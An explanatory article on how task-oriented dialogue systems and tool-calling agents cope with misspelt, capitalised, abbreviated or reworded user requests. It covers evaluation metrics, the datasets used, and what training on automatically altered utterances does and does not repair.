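# How Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems Cope with Varied User Phrasing, and What Training on Altered Utterances Fixes

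## How a dialogue system turns a request into an action

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that completes a practical task for a user through conversation, such as booking a train, changing a hotel reservation or looking up a museum's opening hours. The conversation can take place by text or phone, and it usually takes several turns because few people give every detail at once.

People phrase the same request in many ways. They mistype, abbreviate, hesitate, use regional words and leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A system trained on tidy sentences may fail on careless ones. One common remedy is data augmentation, in which developers add automatically altered copies of training examples to the training data, such as misspelt or reworded requests. How well this works depends a good deal on where in the system the wording causes trouble, so it helps to follow one request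 all the way through.

### One request, step by step

A user might type "I'm looking for a train to Cambridge that gets in by 20:45", a request much like one in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020). *Comparing Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2024) describes the classic design, which sends the request through a chain of modules.

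The understanding module comes first and turns the sentence into a small structured record. It classifies the whole utterance (one message or spoken turn by the user) by its intent, the kind of action the user asks for, which here is finding a train. It also fills slots, which are details the action needs, such as the destination. The slot value is what the user gave for that detail, here Cambridge. To fill slots, the model usually labels each word as the beginning of a slot value, the continuation of one, or neither. "Cambridge" begins a destination, "20:45" begins an arrival time, and the remaining words are the carrier phrase.

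The record then goes to the state tracker, which maintains the dialogue state, the system's estimate of the slot values the user has given so far. If the user adds "on Friday" a turn later, the tracker adds the day and keeps Cambridge and 20:45. Some utterances make no sense without this memory. In one variant from Liu and colleagues, the user mentions trains earlier and then writes only "Yes, to Cambridge, and I would like to arrive by 20:45".

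Next, the policy module picks an action based on the state. The departure station is missing, so the module should request it. Once the list is complete, it should search the timetable and offer a train. Finally, the generation module turns "request: departure" into an English question. Phone systems add speech recognition at the start, to turn audio into text, and a speech synthesiser at the end.

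In this design, only the understanding module processes the user's wording, and the policy works from the record. So if the understanding module mislabels 20:45 as a departure time, the user will get a list of the wrong trains even if every later module works correctly.

*Snips Voice Platform* (2018) shows how closely that front end can depend on the training sentences. Snips, a commercial voice assistant, turned its training sentences into templates. "Set the kitchen lights to blue", for example, became a pattern with one gap for any known room and another for any known colour. The software tried the templates first, which guaranteed a correct result on every training sentence. Requests that matched no template went to a statistical model, which chose an intent and then ran the slot filler for that intent, so choosing the wrong intent also meant running the wrong slot filler.

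### One model instead of four, and agents that call functions

An end-to-end model does most or all of this in a single network. UBAR, one of two such systems in the 2024 comparison, is based on the language model GPT-2. It continues the conversation as a single sequence of text, writing the dialogue state, then the system's action, then the reply. For the Cambridge request, it would write the destination and arrival time, then an action requesting the departure station, then the question to the user. Developers need only one kind of training example instead of one per module. But the user's original words stay in the input throughout, so an odd phrasing can disturb the action or the reply even when the state is correct.

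A tool-calling agent is a large language model that completes tasks by calling functions in other software, such as a booking system. Its developers give the model the conversation and a written list of functions with the arguments each one takes, so they don't need to train an intent classifier or a slot filler. For the same request, the agent might output `search_trains(destination="Cambridge", arrive_by="20:45")`. Ordinary software then runs the search, and the model writes a reply from the results.

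In function calling, choosing the function corresponds to intent classification and filling in the arguments corresponds to slot filling, so unusual wording can lead to the wrong function or put 20:45 in the wrong argument. It can also lead the agent to call a function too early, with a made-up departure station, instead of asking the user for one. A booking often takes more than one call, and a wrong station in the first search will carry over into the reservation. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) treats coordinating many tools over a long task as a different level of ability from making a single call.

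By 2026 research had moved a long way towards this last design. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (August 2026) describes a shift from separate modules to general language models that developers adapt to a task. Its training method let models with 8 billion parameters match, and sometimes outperform, models with 70 billion. *DuIVRS-2* (2026) uses a language model in an automated phone system that collects details about points of interest. The traditional arrangement for speech is still a chain of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis. *VoxMind* (2026) notes that models which take in audio directly generally lag behind text models at forming correct function calls.

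Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten gewinnen im Schweizer Kundenservice an Boden* (2026) reported in October that more than a third of Swiss firms already use AI agents in customer service. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents of some kind, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Neither figure shows how many intent-and-slot pipelines are still running.

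### Keeping score

Intent accuracy is the share of utterances for which the system picks the right intent. Slot F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the system's reported slot values that are correct, and recall, the share of the users' slot values that the system reports correctly. Suppose users give ten slot values and the system reports eight, of which six are correct. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, or 67 on the usual 0 to 100 scale. Only exact matches count, so "Cambridge" is wrong if the user said "Cambridge North".

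A model can score high on both intent accuracy and slot F1 and still get a fair number of requests wrong. *A Survey on Spoken Language Understanding* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) lists a model with 98.0 percent intent accuracy and a slot F1 of 96.1 on ATIS, a set of flight queries. That model got the intent and every slot right in only 88.8 percent of utterances, so about one request in nine had at least one error.

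Both measures apply to single utterances. For a whole conversation, the usual measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the entire dialogue state is correct. It is much stricter because the state accumulates, so an error in one turn can carry into later ones. In the invented conversation below, the system misses one slot value, perhaps because its training data had many examples of "arrive by" and very few of "be there by".

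| Turn | User | What the system adds to the state | Whole state correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need a train from London to Cambridge | departure = London, destination = Cambridge | yes |
| 2 | I have to be there by 20:45 | nothing | no |
| 3 | On Friday | day = Friday | no |
| 4 | For two people | people = 2 | no |
| 5 | Yes, book that one | nothing (correctly) | no |

The system caught four of the user's five slot values and added no false ones. Precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and slot F1 is 89 percent. Joint goal accuracy is 1/5, or 20 percent. In general, a single uncorrected mistake at turn *k* of an *n*-turn conversation gives a joint goal accuracy of (*k* − 1)/*n*. If the system had instead missed the number of passengers at turn 4, it would have scored 60 percent, although it would still have missed only one value.

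The harshness is partly justified. If a user has to be in Cambridge by 20:45 and gets a ticket for a later train, a score of 89 percent overstates how well the system served them. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) found that failures do build up this way in practice. In its tests, the early part of a dialogue, sometimes only the first quarter, already contained useful signs that the whole dialogue would fail.

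Still, it is hard to tell from this measure how many separate mistakes a system makes. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) examined one tracker, SOM-DST, on 999 test conversations. In 642 of them the state was wrong at the last turn, and the first error was mostly near the beginning. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022) ran the same tracker in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* and got a joint goal accuracy of 53 percent, but about 83 percent when they scored only how it handled the new information in each turn.

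The reference answers can also be wrong. Dey and colleagues describe a six-turn conversation in which the tracker is marked wrong from the third turn on and scores 2/6, or 33 percent. It had left out a hotel's location and star rating, which the user never asked for. The system had mentioned them in passing, and the annotators had added them to the state. A low joint goal accuracy can therefore come from the labels as well as from the user's wording.

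Slot accuracy, the popular alternative, is too lenient. It checks every possible slot at every turn, including the many that should be empty, so the same conversation scores 94 percent. A tracker that never records anything would score about 81 percent. Both measures are still standard, and *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) uses them as its main metrics. Tool-calling agents often have no written state to compare, so a benchmark such as tau-bench checks the database at the end of the conversation instead.

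### Four datasets, and who wrote them

Much of the evidence on varied phrasing comes from four collections of English requests.

ATIS is a dataset of spoken questions about flights. Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, in *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*, recorded the first 1,041 of them from Texas Instruments staff. Most of the staff presumably thought they were talking to a computer, but two hidden people typed up the questions and looked up the answers. The version now in common use has 4,478 training, 500 development and 893 test utterances, with 21 intents, according to *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025).

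The SNIPS dataset, from the voice assistant company of that name, contains short commands to an assistant, such as requests to play a song, book a restaurant, or give the weather. Paid crowd workers wrote the commands, which cover seven intents. The usual split has 13,084 utterances for training and 700 each for validation and testing.

MultiWOZ contains 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk, covering seven domains that include trains, hotels and restaurants. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) had 1,249 crowd workers play the two parts. The clerk searched a database through a web form, and the contents of that form became the recorded dialogue state.

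*Frames* is smaller, with 1,369 typed conversations about holiday packages. El Asri, Schulz and colleagues (2017) collected them from 12 participants over 20 days and designed the dataset around users who compare several options before choosing one.

Most of the people in these collections had no real need for what they requested. They were following written tasks, and the wording of those tasks influenced what they typed. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) found that some MultiWOZ users copied the instructions almost word for word. Others came close, such as the one who wanted "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". They suspect an ordinary diner would just type "Chinese restaurant". *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) reports more generally that the examples,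 instructions and context workers see shift their wording in systematic ways.

The instructions also fix the course of the conversation. In MultiWOZ, the search for a hotel never takes more than two attempts, because the script supplies a fallback that works. Users finish each reservation before they start the next, and never change the restaurant because of the train times. *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018) notes that some workers give every constraint in a single turn, which real users may well not do.

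Dataset builders also cleaned up the language. El Asri and colleagues told the users in Frames to try to spell correctly and avoid uncommon slang. For SNIPS, the company gave each worker an intent and the slot values to include, rejected any sentence that left a value out, and had other workers check the wording and spelling. Even in ATIS, where people spoke freely and 18 percent of the utterances contained a hesitation or slip, the hidden typist left the stumbles out of the transcription meant for text-based systems.

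There were good reasons to collect data this way. Misspelt or mislabelled examples hurt a small training set, and a crowd produces more variety than one engineer writing templates, which is why Snips paid a crowd to write its sentences. But the test sentences came from the same process as the training sentences. Test data collected this way and left unaltered is called a clean test set. A model can score well on it by learning the habits of people following instructions, so the score cannot show how the model copes with anyone else.

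The best evidence of the problems this causes comes from a neighbouring field, answering questions about photographs. Researchers had built a large set of questions by asking sighted crowd workers to stump a "smart robot". The VizWiz project instead gathered questions from blind people who wanted the answers. Many of these questions were incomplete or conversational, about a fifth required reading text in the picture, and models of the day struggled with them.

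### Two tests of robustness

A dialogue system is robust if it gives the right output when the wording changes, whether or not the request changes too. Checking both cases requires two tests. Liu and colleagues take the tests' names from CheckList, an earlier method for testing language models.

An invariance test changes the wording and leaves the request alone. "I'm looking for a train to Cambridge that gets in by 20:45" becomes "need to be in cambrige by 20:45, any trains?", and the output must stay exactly as it was. A directional expectation test changes a detail of the request. Put Liverpool where Cambridge stood, and the destination in the output must become Liverpool while the arrival time stays put. (A place name that never occurred in training makes this harder, which is a difficulty of its own.)

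A bad program can easily pass either test alone. One that answers "train, Cambridge, 20:45" to every message passes every invariance test. One that copies whatever word follows "train to" handles "train to Liverpool" correctly but fails on "any trains going Liverpool way". In practice, researchers alter a whole test set, work out the correct label for each altered utterance, and compute slot F1 or joint goal accuracy against those labels. Any drop from the score on the original test set measures how much the alteration hurt performance.

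These tests depend on matching each alteration to the right test, and you can't tell which one that is from the slot values alone. Changing "by 20:45" to "after 20:45" leaves both slot values unchanged, but the user now wants a different train. Swapping "from" and "to" in "from London to Cambridge" reverses the journey. Anyone who alters utterances automatically has to catch such cases, or the altered copy will keep a label that no longer matches the request.

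## How altered training utterances are made, labelled and mixed in

Data augmentation follows much the same steps whatever kind of phrasing it imitates. A program changes the wording of a labelled utterance and carries the labels over, and a filter discards copies that look wrong. The developer then adds the remaining copies to the original training data and trains the model on the mixture. Most of the effort goes into keeping the labels correct rather than changing the wording.

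Training itself changes very little. A model learns by reducing its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. For a model that predicts an intent and a label for every word, the loss on an utterance *x* with labels *y* is usually

ℓ(*x*, *y*) = −log p(right intent) − Σ log p(right label for each word)

With altered copies *x*′ and their labels *y*′ in the mixture, the total becomes

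*L* = Σ ℓ(*x*, *y*) over the originals + λ × Σ ℓ(*x*′, *y*′) over the copies

The weight λ sets how much an altered copy counts compared with an original. Setting λ = 1 is the same as pooling the two sets. If the model gives a copy's correct intent a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and with λ = 0.1 the copy adds 0.16 to the total. A low weight limits the harm from wrongly labelled copies, but it also limits what the model learns from correctly labelled ones.

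Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, gave each altered copy a weight of 0.1 when training on Facebook's alarm and weather requests. Each original had five copies, so together the copies counted half as much as the original. The exact value mattered little, since accuracy on unaltered development data fell by less than a point even at equal weight.

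### One alarm request through back-translation

Back-translation rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back. The Facebook team translated "put all alarms on pause" into Czech and back and got "put all alarms on a break". Going through Spanish gave "set all alarms on pause". A translation system can return several likely versions of a sentence, so one round trip can yield several rewordings. The team kept the top five and removed any that were already in the training data.

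The program copies the original intent label to the altered utterance because the user still wants to pause the alarms. Slot labels are harder to copy because they belong to individual words, which may have moved or changed. For example, the dataset might mark "all" as the slot value for which alarms the user means.

| Word in the original | Match in the copy | Slot label carried over |
|---|---|---|
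| put | put | none |
| all | all | which alarms |
| alarms | alarms | none |
| on | on | none |
| pause | no good match | none |

Jolly, Falke and colleagues describe how to do this matching automatically in *Data-Efficient Paraphrase Generation to Bootstrap Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*. The program compares every word of the original with every word of the copy and scores their similarity by how many letters would have to change to turn one into the other. It then goes through the original from left to right, pairs each word with its closest match, and moves the slot labels across. "Pause" has no real counterpart in "a break", but no label is lost because "pause" didn't have one.

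Matching by spelling fails when the translation rewrites the slot value. If "wake me at half past seven" comes back as "wake me at 7:30", the program finds no match and the copy goes into training with its time unlabelled, so the model learns to ignore "7:30". *Enhancing NLU with Paraphrasing in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Xue, 2025), a student thesis, found a similar problem with rewordings from large language models. The rewordings helped intent recognition when data were scarce, but slot labelling gained little because the slot positions no longer lined up. The problem was worse for times and places than for food types and price ranges.

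The alternative is to train the model on the original utterances, run it on each altered copy and keep the slot labels it predicts. Einolghozati and colleagues labelled slots this way and copied the intent from the original. A trained model may well recognise "7:30" as a time, but any label it gets wrong goes back into its training data as if it were correct. The method also needs a reasonably good model to begin with. Jolly and colleagues had only about 100 utterances for each new feature in their public test, so they used matching instead.

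Developers can also avoid the problem by hiding the slot values before rewording. *Comparing Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* replaces each value with a marked number, translates the sentence into French and back, and then restores the value. "A train to Cambridge by 20:45" would become "a train to #1 by #2" before translation. In *Delexicalized Paraphrase Generation* (2020), Yu, Arkoudas and Hamza at Amazon trained a model to reword sentences that already had numbered blanks, such as "play SLOT1 by SLOT2 please". The model kept the slots intact 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 92 percent for more elaborate designs.

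Hiding slot values behind placeholders keeps their labels correct, but the copies never show the model a new way to say a time or a place. It also doesn't stop the rest of the sentence from changing meaning. Yu and colleagues counted two sentences as paraphrases if they had the same intent and the same set of slots, so "trains before {time}" and "trains after {time}" would qualify.

Only the user's side of the conversation should change. Quan and Xiong (2019), in *Effective Data Augmentation Approaches to End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested this on 676 restaurant conversations. They measured success F1, which reflects whether the system supplies the details users ask for, such as a phone number. Back-translating the users' turns through four languages raised it from a baseline of 0.832 to 0.869. Back-translating both sides lowered it to 0.822, and swapping synonyms into the system's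 replies alone lowered it to 0.775. The model learns to produce those replies, so any awkwardness in them can end up in its output.

### When the rewording changes the request

Sometimes the altered copy no longer matches its label. Besides back-translation, Einolghozati and colleagues used a noisier generator, which turned "are the roads icy" into "are the roads snowy", though a driver worried about ice needs a different answer. It also turned a question about whether the snow had gone from Seattle into one about whether it was there.

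In conversation, "cancel the alarm" can be taken to mean "pause the alarm", but the Facebook dataset has a separate intent for each. If "cancel the alarm" is added to the training data as a paraphrase of a pause request and keeps the pause label, the model learns to pause alarms that users want to cancel.

An altered utterance can also omit information from the original. *Contextual Data Augmentation for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Axman, Ray and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks for an expensive restaurant that serves Indian food, and the generated replacement asks for Indian food without mentioning the price. If the recorded dialogue state stays the same, the model learns to fill in a price range that the user didn't give.

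Yet looser rewrites can help more than close paraphrases. On MultiWOZ, Axman and colleagues found that close paraphrases left the system's success rate roughly unchanged, at 0.722 against 0.733 without augmentation. Their own generator, which wrote a new user turn to fit the surrounding conversation, raised the rate to 0.816. That was the best of eight versions, and the others ranged from 0.728 to 0.794, so some of the gain may be luck. On a second dataset, the score for requested slots did not improve, which they attributed to not relabelling the slots in the new turns.

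### Which copies to discard

The simplest filter checks that the slot values survived. Jolly and colleagues kept a copy only if it still had at least one word of every value, a lenient test that would pass a copy that shortened "Cambridge North" to "Cambridge". Liu and colleagues dropped rewordings that lost or added information. *LINGUIST* (2022) has a language model write utterances with the slot values already in brackets, and reports that 71.5 percent of them passed a check for broken brackets and for missing, extra or miscopied slots. When only the slot values are meant to change, *Augmenting Slot Values and Contexts for Spoken Language Understanding with Pretrained Models* (2021) discards copies in which the carrier phrase has changed too.

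Another filter scores fluency, usually with a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log p(each word, given the words before it))

Here *n* is the number of words. A language model that gives every word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower values mean more predictable text. *LINGUIST* kept the candidate with the lowest perplexity among those that passed its slot check. This removes garbled sentences but also favours the most conventional wording, which is a drawback when preparing a system for people who type "need cambrige train asap".

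The strictest common filter uses a trained model to check each altered utterance. The 2024 comparison used it when replacing words with similar ones. For each word, the program drew candidates from the ten most similar words and ran the altered sentence through a model trained on the original sentences. If the predicted dialogue state or system action changed, the program discarded the candidate and tried another. Without this check, the replacements could make the final system worse.

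Yu and colleagues kept a rewording only if the original model still predicted the same intent, and just 54 to 62 percent passed. Adding these rewordings to the training data reduced intent errors on live Alexa requests by less than 3 percent and slot errors by 1 to 8 percent, depending on the generator.

This filter can't tell a bad copy from a good copy that the model misclassifies. Facebook's original model assigned a different intent to "put all alarms on a break" than to "put all alarms on pause". The filter would therefore discard the altered version, although the meaning is the same and the model evidently needed to be trained on such wording. It would also correctly discard "are the roads snowy". The remaining copies mostly use wording that the model already handles. Training on them can still make the model more confident in right answers, but the discarded copies may have been more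 useful for robustness.

Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, offer some evidence on what is lost by discarding doubtful utterances. They had language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters write training utterances for each intent. To find the doubtful ones, they used a sentence encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that are similar for similar sentences. They averaged the numbers for a few real examples of each intent and flagged any generated utterance that was closer to another intent's average than to its own. In one case, a sentence meant to ask which countries a bank supports was closer to questions about where its card is accepted.

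In a dataset of conversations with a hospital receptionist robot, which covers eight broad intents, two of the three encoders flagged over 40 percent of the utterances generated by one model. The share was under 20 percent on BANKING77 and CLINC150, which have many narrower intents. With five real and ten generated examples per intent, dropping the flagged utterances raised F1 on the hospital data from 75.7 to between 78 and 81, but lowered it on CLINC150 from 85.1 to between 82 and 83. With only two real examples per intent, dropping them lowered F1 on CLINC150 by 8 to 10 points.

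Dropping copies therefore seems to help only when a large share of them are wrong. Otherwise the model loses more from having fewer examples than it gains from cleaner ones. An encoder working from two examples will also flag many correct but unusual sentences. Castillo-López and colleagues got more consistent results by asking the language model to rewrite each flagged utterance and telling it which wrong intent the utterance resembled. On BANKING77 and CLINC150 with five real examples, this gave gains of less than a point.

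### Eight methods on a tenth of the data

The 2024 comparison tested eight augmentation methods. Its main system was UBAR, which is based on GPT-2, so the scores are dated, but the pattern is still informative. The researchers took 850 MultiWOZ conversations, a tenth of the training set, and made one altered copy of each. They did this for three random tenths and averaged the results.

The score is (Inform + Success)/2 + BLEU. Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the system made a suitable recommendation. Success is the percentage in which it also gave all the information the user requested. BLEU measures word overlap between the system's reply and a person's.

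| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | trains on the tenth alone | 75.88 |
| Word2Vec replacement | swaps in words with similar numerical representations | 84.69 |
| Fragment rotation | moves parts of the sentence around the verb | 84.59 |
| PEGASUS | rewords with a model trained to paraphrase | 83.16 |
| Language-model paraphrase | asks GPT-3.5 to reword | 81.48 |
| Back-translation | goes through French | 81.31 |
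| Act-response substitution | borrows system replies from turns with the same dialogue state | 80.78 |
| RoBERTa replacement | swaps in words that a language model predicts | 80.11 |
| Dialogue tree | joins turns from different conversations | 79.94 |
| Full training set | trains on all the original conversations | 105.1 |

Every method helped, closing from about 14 percent to about 30 percent of the gap to the full training set. Fragment rotation came within a tenth of a point of the best method, although it produces word orders that few English speakers would use. So the benefit probably comes partly from having more varied examples, whether or not they resemble what users type.

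The gain shrank quickly as the real data grew. The next table gives the best score among the top three methods at each size. In it, ×5 means each original plus four altered copies.

| Original conversations | No copies | ×2 | ×3 | ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (2%) | 32.02 | 46.59 | 61.13 | 66.20 |
| 850 (10%) | 75.88 | 84.69 | 82.39 | 80.23 |
| 2,125 (25%) | 92.52 | 93.41 | 93.18 | 90.63 |

With 170 training conversations, adding four altered copies of each doubled the score. With 850, one copy worked best in the detailed results, although the paper's text recommends two. With 2,125, one copy added less than a point and four made the system worse. Adding real conversations helped far more than adding copies. Going from 850 to 2,125 raised the score by almost 17 points without augmentation.

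How much data counts as scarce depends on the task. On KVRET, a set of shorter conversations about weather, navigation and schedules, augmentation raised the score by up to 9 points when the system had 120 training conversations. With 250, the system already scored 92.16 without augmentation, and from there on every augmentation method lowered the score.

All of these results come from clean test sets, so they measure how well altered copies make up for missing training data rather than how robust the system is. A system could gain nine points on unaltered MultiWOZ and still fail on "cambrige", or get much better at handling misspellings without gaining any points there. Measuring robustness requires altered test utterances. In matched augmentation, researchers train on the same kind of alteration that the test applies, so a good score is only weak evidence that the system can cope with other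 kinds of variation.

### Having a language model write the data

A large language model can reword a request or write a new one from a description of the intent. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT in place of the workers. It found that ChatGPT's rewordings were reliable and more varied than the crowd's, and that intent classifiers trained on either set were about equally robust.

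Making the wording more varied can make it less faithful to the original meaning. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) compared back-translation with paraphrasing by language models for classifying emotions in text. Paraphrasing gave more varied words, but back-translation mostly stayed closer to the original meaning, and the best classifier used it.

In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) used no labelled utterances. They gave GPT-4.1-mini only the definitions of the intents and had it write whole conversations. Classifiers trained on these conversations were 86 to 93 percent as accurate as when they were trained on human-labelled data. On requests from a real trip-planning system, one classifier reached 76.5 percent accuracy with the synthetic data and 84.3 percent with the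 human-labelled data.

One problem with such data is repetition, because a model given the same prompt thousands of times writes much the same sentence each time. The team tried varying the topics, such as the destination and the number of travellers, and the writing style, with instructions to use bare keywords, slang or a demanding tone. On the trip-planning data, a small Llama classifier scored 66.0 percent with neither, 71.5 with varied topics and 75.1 with varied styles. A second classifier improved with varied styles but got worse with varied topics.

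The other fault is wrong labels. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, checked every generated turn, and the team removed those it assigned to a different intent, which were 7 to 9 percent of the total. When the conversations had no set topic or style, this raised the Llama classifier's accuracy from 66.0 to 68.8 percent. But GPT-4.1's F1 on human-labelled requests from the same system was only 0.64, so some of the turns it rejected were probably labelled correctly.

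Fixing the style of utterances after generating them is also risky, because it can change their intent. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained models to rewrite generated utterances to sound more human, and one model changed the intent in 7.4 percent of cases, as judged by GPT-4.1. In most comparisons, asking for varied styles from the start worked better than rewriting.

The similarity of the generated utterances hurt performance most when the team used them for two intents and human utterances for the rest. Average F1 on those two intents was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when the training data for every intent was generated. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the language model's style with those two intents, and real users' requests don't have that style. A company adding a feature to an existing assistant could easily end up with this mixture, since it has years of real requests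 for the old intents and none for the new one.

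## Typing errors, capitals, abbreviations and synonyms

Researchers can easily use rules to imitate the typing errors and abbreviations in a message like "need 2 get 2 cambrige by 20:45", so they can alter the training and test data in several ways and see which alterations help with which failures.

### How a small change causes an error

One cause is the way language models process text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many developers then trained further for intents and slots, uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into word pieces. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of about 29,000 common words and fragments. It takes the longest entry that matches the start of a word, then repeats this with the rest of the word. "Would" is in the vocabulary and stays whole, but "WOULD" is not and becomes W, O, U and LD. A misspelt "what" can become "wa" and "t".

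For each piece, the model has learned a list of numbers that reflects how people use it. The numbers for "would" come from many ordinary sentences, while those for a lone W or U come mostly from initials and scraps of rare words, so they carry little of the meaning. An intent classifier can often still work despite one misspelled word, because the rest of the sentence is intact, but a slot filler has to label every piece, including the strange ones. A message typed entirely in capitals leaves hardly any intact words for either to use.

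Newer tokenizers still do this. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3's tokenizer keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into RUN and NING, and that it needs six pieces for "UNBELIEVABLY" against three for "unbelievably". Gemma-2's tokenizer keeps "RUNNING" whole, so the split depends largely on which capitalised words are in the vocabulary.

The other cause is narrow training data. In ATIS, the collection of flight queries, "flight" usually goes with the intent of finding a flight, "fare" with asking a price and "plane" with asking about the type of aircraft. A model can score well by learning those pairings and making little use of the rest of the sentence. If a user then asks for "planes from Boston to Denver", meaning flights, the model wrongly predicts the aircraft intent.

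ATIS is especially prone to this. Its utterances average 11.3 words, against 9.1 in SNIPS, the set of voice-assistant commands, but its carrier phrases use only 430 different words, compared with 842 in SNIPS.

### Seven kinds of noise

These figures come from *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021), an Amazon study that tested BERT-era models. The researchers chose seven kinds of variation that they often saw in conversations between people and bots, and built separate test and training versions of each.

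| Kind | Example | How they made the test utterances | How they made the training copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | BOOK A FLIGHT | capitalised every letter | capitalised half the words |
| Misspellings | book a flite | swapped 15% of words for errors from a public list of real misspellings | keyboard rules |
| Abbreviations | San Jose 2 NYC | staff wrote them | a list of common abbreviations, plus rules such as dropping vowels |
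| Synonyms | reserve a flight | staff wrote them | a thesaurus, keeping the most fluent option |
| Word forms | start booking a flight | staff wrote them | a database of 120,000 word pairs, keeping the most fluent option |
| Paraphrases | can you book me a flight | staff wrote them | back-translation through Chinese |
| Punctuation (ATIS only) | to NYC. | staff added it | a neural network that inserts punctuation |

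When the program puts a typing error in a word, it replaces a letter 43 percent of the time, adds one 33 percent, drops one 18 percent and swaps two neighbouring letters 6 percent. A new letter always comes from an adjacent key, so "d" can become "f", "s", "e" or "c". For example, "flights" might become "flithts" when a letter is replaced or "flghts" when one is dropped. The team settled on altering a fifth of the words, so each word has about a 9 percent chance (0.2 × 0.43) of having a letter replaced.

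For the handwritten kinds, trained staff worked from about 200 utterances in each dataset and skipped any they couldn't alter naturally, which left only 99 abbreviated utterances for ATIS and 98 for SNIPS. Other staff checked a quarter of each set, and at least 95 percent of that sample had to look realistic. The writers could change only the carrier phrase, so the test leaves out shortened names such as "SF" for "San Francisco", which people often use when they abbreviate.

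How far to trust each result depends on how much the two columns differ. Capitals follow nearly the same rule in both, so they are the clearest case of matched augmentation. For misspellings, the model is trained on invented errors and tested on errors that people really made. Synonyms are harder still, because the words listed in a thesaurus often differ from the ones people choose.

### What the noise did, and what training on it repaired

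The team trained BERT on the original data alone and on the original data plus a mixture of all the alterations, and averaged each result over three training runs. In the table below, the number before the arrow is for the model trained without the mixture, and the number after it is for the model trained with it. The "unaltered" row gives the average result on the clean versions of the altered utterances.

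| Test utterances | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.9 → 97.5 | 94.5 → 94.5 | 98.3 → 98.8 | 97.0 → 95.8 |
| Capitals | 72.2 → 98.3 | 22.7 → 94.9 | 23.3 → 98.6 | 5.0 → 90.4 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 → 98.0 | 86.5 → 95.0 | 98.7 → 98.9 | 91.2 → 94.6 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 → 89.2 | 78.0 → 92.0 | 97.6 → 98.6 | 88.1 → 95.7 |
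| Synonyms | 76.8 → 91.7 | 91.0 → 90.5 | 98.5 → 98.8 | 96.3 → 95.0 |
| Word forms | 97.4 → 97.1 | 94.7 → 95.0 | 98.0 → 98.7 | 96.5 → 96.6 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 → 91.4 | 89.8 → 89.4 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 94.9 → 94.8 |
| Punctuation | 98.9 → 99.2 | 87.8 → 94.4 | – | – |

Capitals did by far the most damage. On SNIPS, intent accuracy fell from about 98 percent to 23.3, not far above the 14 percent that guessing among seven intents would give, and slot F1 fell to 5.0. BERT's intent accuracy fell less on ATIS, to 72.2 percent. But flight searches make up 70.8 percent of the ATIS test set, as Ganesh, Dozier and Seals report in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), so a program that answered "flight" to everything would score almost as well.

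Training on the mixture reversed nearly all of these losses. Sengupta and colleagues report average gains of 10.8 points in intent accuracy and 15 points in slot F1 across both datasets, and capitals account for most of that. On SNIPS, intent accuracy rose by 75 points under capitals but by an average of 0.6 under the other five kinds of noise, because those had barely lowered it.

A simpler fix may be to convert all text to lower case. The team used the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from small letters, but another version lowercases its input, and a developer can do the same for any system with one line of code. ATIS is already in lower case, so an ATIS request typed in capitals would become identical to the original. SNIPS would lose the capitals on names, which help a slot filler spot them. Still, a developer worried only about users with caps lock on has good reason to try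 this before making thousands of altered copies.

The proportions in the mixture mattered. With 10 percent of each kind, slot F1 under capitals reached only 67.1 on SNIPS. Tuning each proportion on validation data gave a final mixture with 50 percent capitals, 15 percent abbreviations and 10 percent synonyms, among others. This mixture lowered slot F1 on unaltered SNIPS utterances by a little more than a point. It also lengthened training on ATIS from 13 minutes to 57, which is still short for a model of this size.

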